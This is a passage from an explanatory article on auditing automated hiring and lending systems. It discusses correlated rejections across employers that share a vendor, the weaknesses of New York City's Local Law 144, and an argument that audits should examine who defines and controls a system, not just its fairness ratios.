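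When many employers use the same vendor, an applicant can be rejected everywhere they apply, another problem that an audit of a single employer would miss. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Researchers in an earlier experiment sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, but the rate of repeated rejection there was close to that expected by chance. Repeated rejections need not follow racial lines, so a test that compares groups could miss them too.

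### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help decide who gets hired or promoted. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

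The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. The law also doesn't require auditors to test for age or disability bias, search for proxies, or show that the tool identifies good workers. A vendor can supply data from several employers for a single audit, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all of this data without separating it by job or even by employer. An auditor who followed the example could therefore publish the 0.90 in the table above and leave out the 0.50.

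Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them, and earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that this limits the law's effect. If an employer publishes nothing, an applicant can't tell whether it has broken the law or considers its tool exempt.

A published audit gives employers little legal protection. Bana told Dunham that the employer is liable, not the vendor. However, a federal judge in a case against the software company Workday has ruled that a vendor can count as an employer when it screens applicants for its clients. The simplest improvement would be to publish a ratio for every position with enough applicants. Small employers would often have too few, so pooled data may be their only way to detect anything.

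### Whether auditors should question the goal

All these audits took the system's purpose as given and tested how fairly the system carried it out. The Upstart monitor assumed that predicting repayments accurately was a legitimate business need, and said that checking this assumption was outside its scope. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that such an audit can make an unjust policy look respectable. Their main example is the health-care tool that accurately predicted costs instead of illness.

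They want every important audit to answer four more questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by its errors, and who can challenge a decision. For a public agency, the answers would include whether it can leave a vendor without losing its data, and whether it saves money by making applicants spend time on appeals.

One reply is that auditors have no mandate to make policy. A lender and a civil rights group can agree on how to calculate an approval ratio while disagreeing about what loans are for, and the Upstart monitorship might never have started if the monitor had been free to reject the company's business model. Existing frameworks also address part of the problem, as Ragnedda and Ruiu acknowledge. The US standards agency NIST asks organisations to decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all, and the EU's AI Act requires some organisations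 to assess the effects on fundamental rights. But NIST's framework is voluntary, and the EU only encourages organisations to involve affected people where appropriate.

The reply is persuasive about broad political aims, but much less so about the choice of label. That choice is a technical decision that an auditor can test, as the researchers in the health-care case did. The choice of label also matters for pymetrics, whose models learned to find people who resembled a client's current employees. If an employer has hired few Black people, a model can identify such people accurately and still pass over good Black applicants. An auditor who reports only the impact ratio will miss this, but could ask the employer for performance records and check whether people who play pymetrics' games like its current staff do better work.
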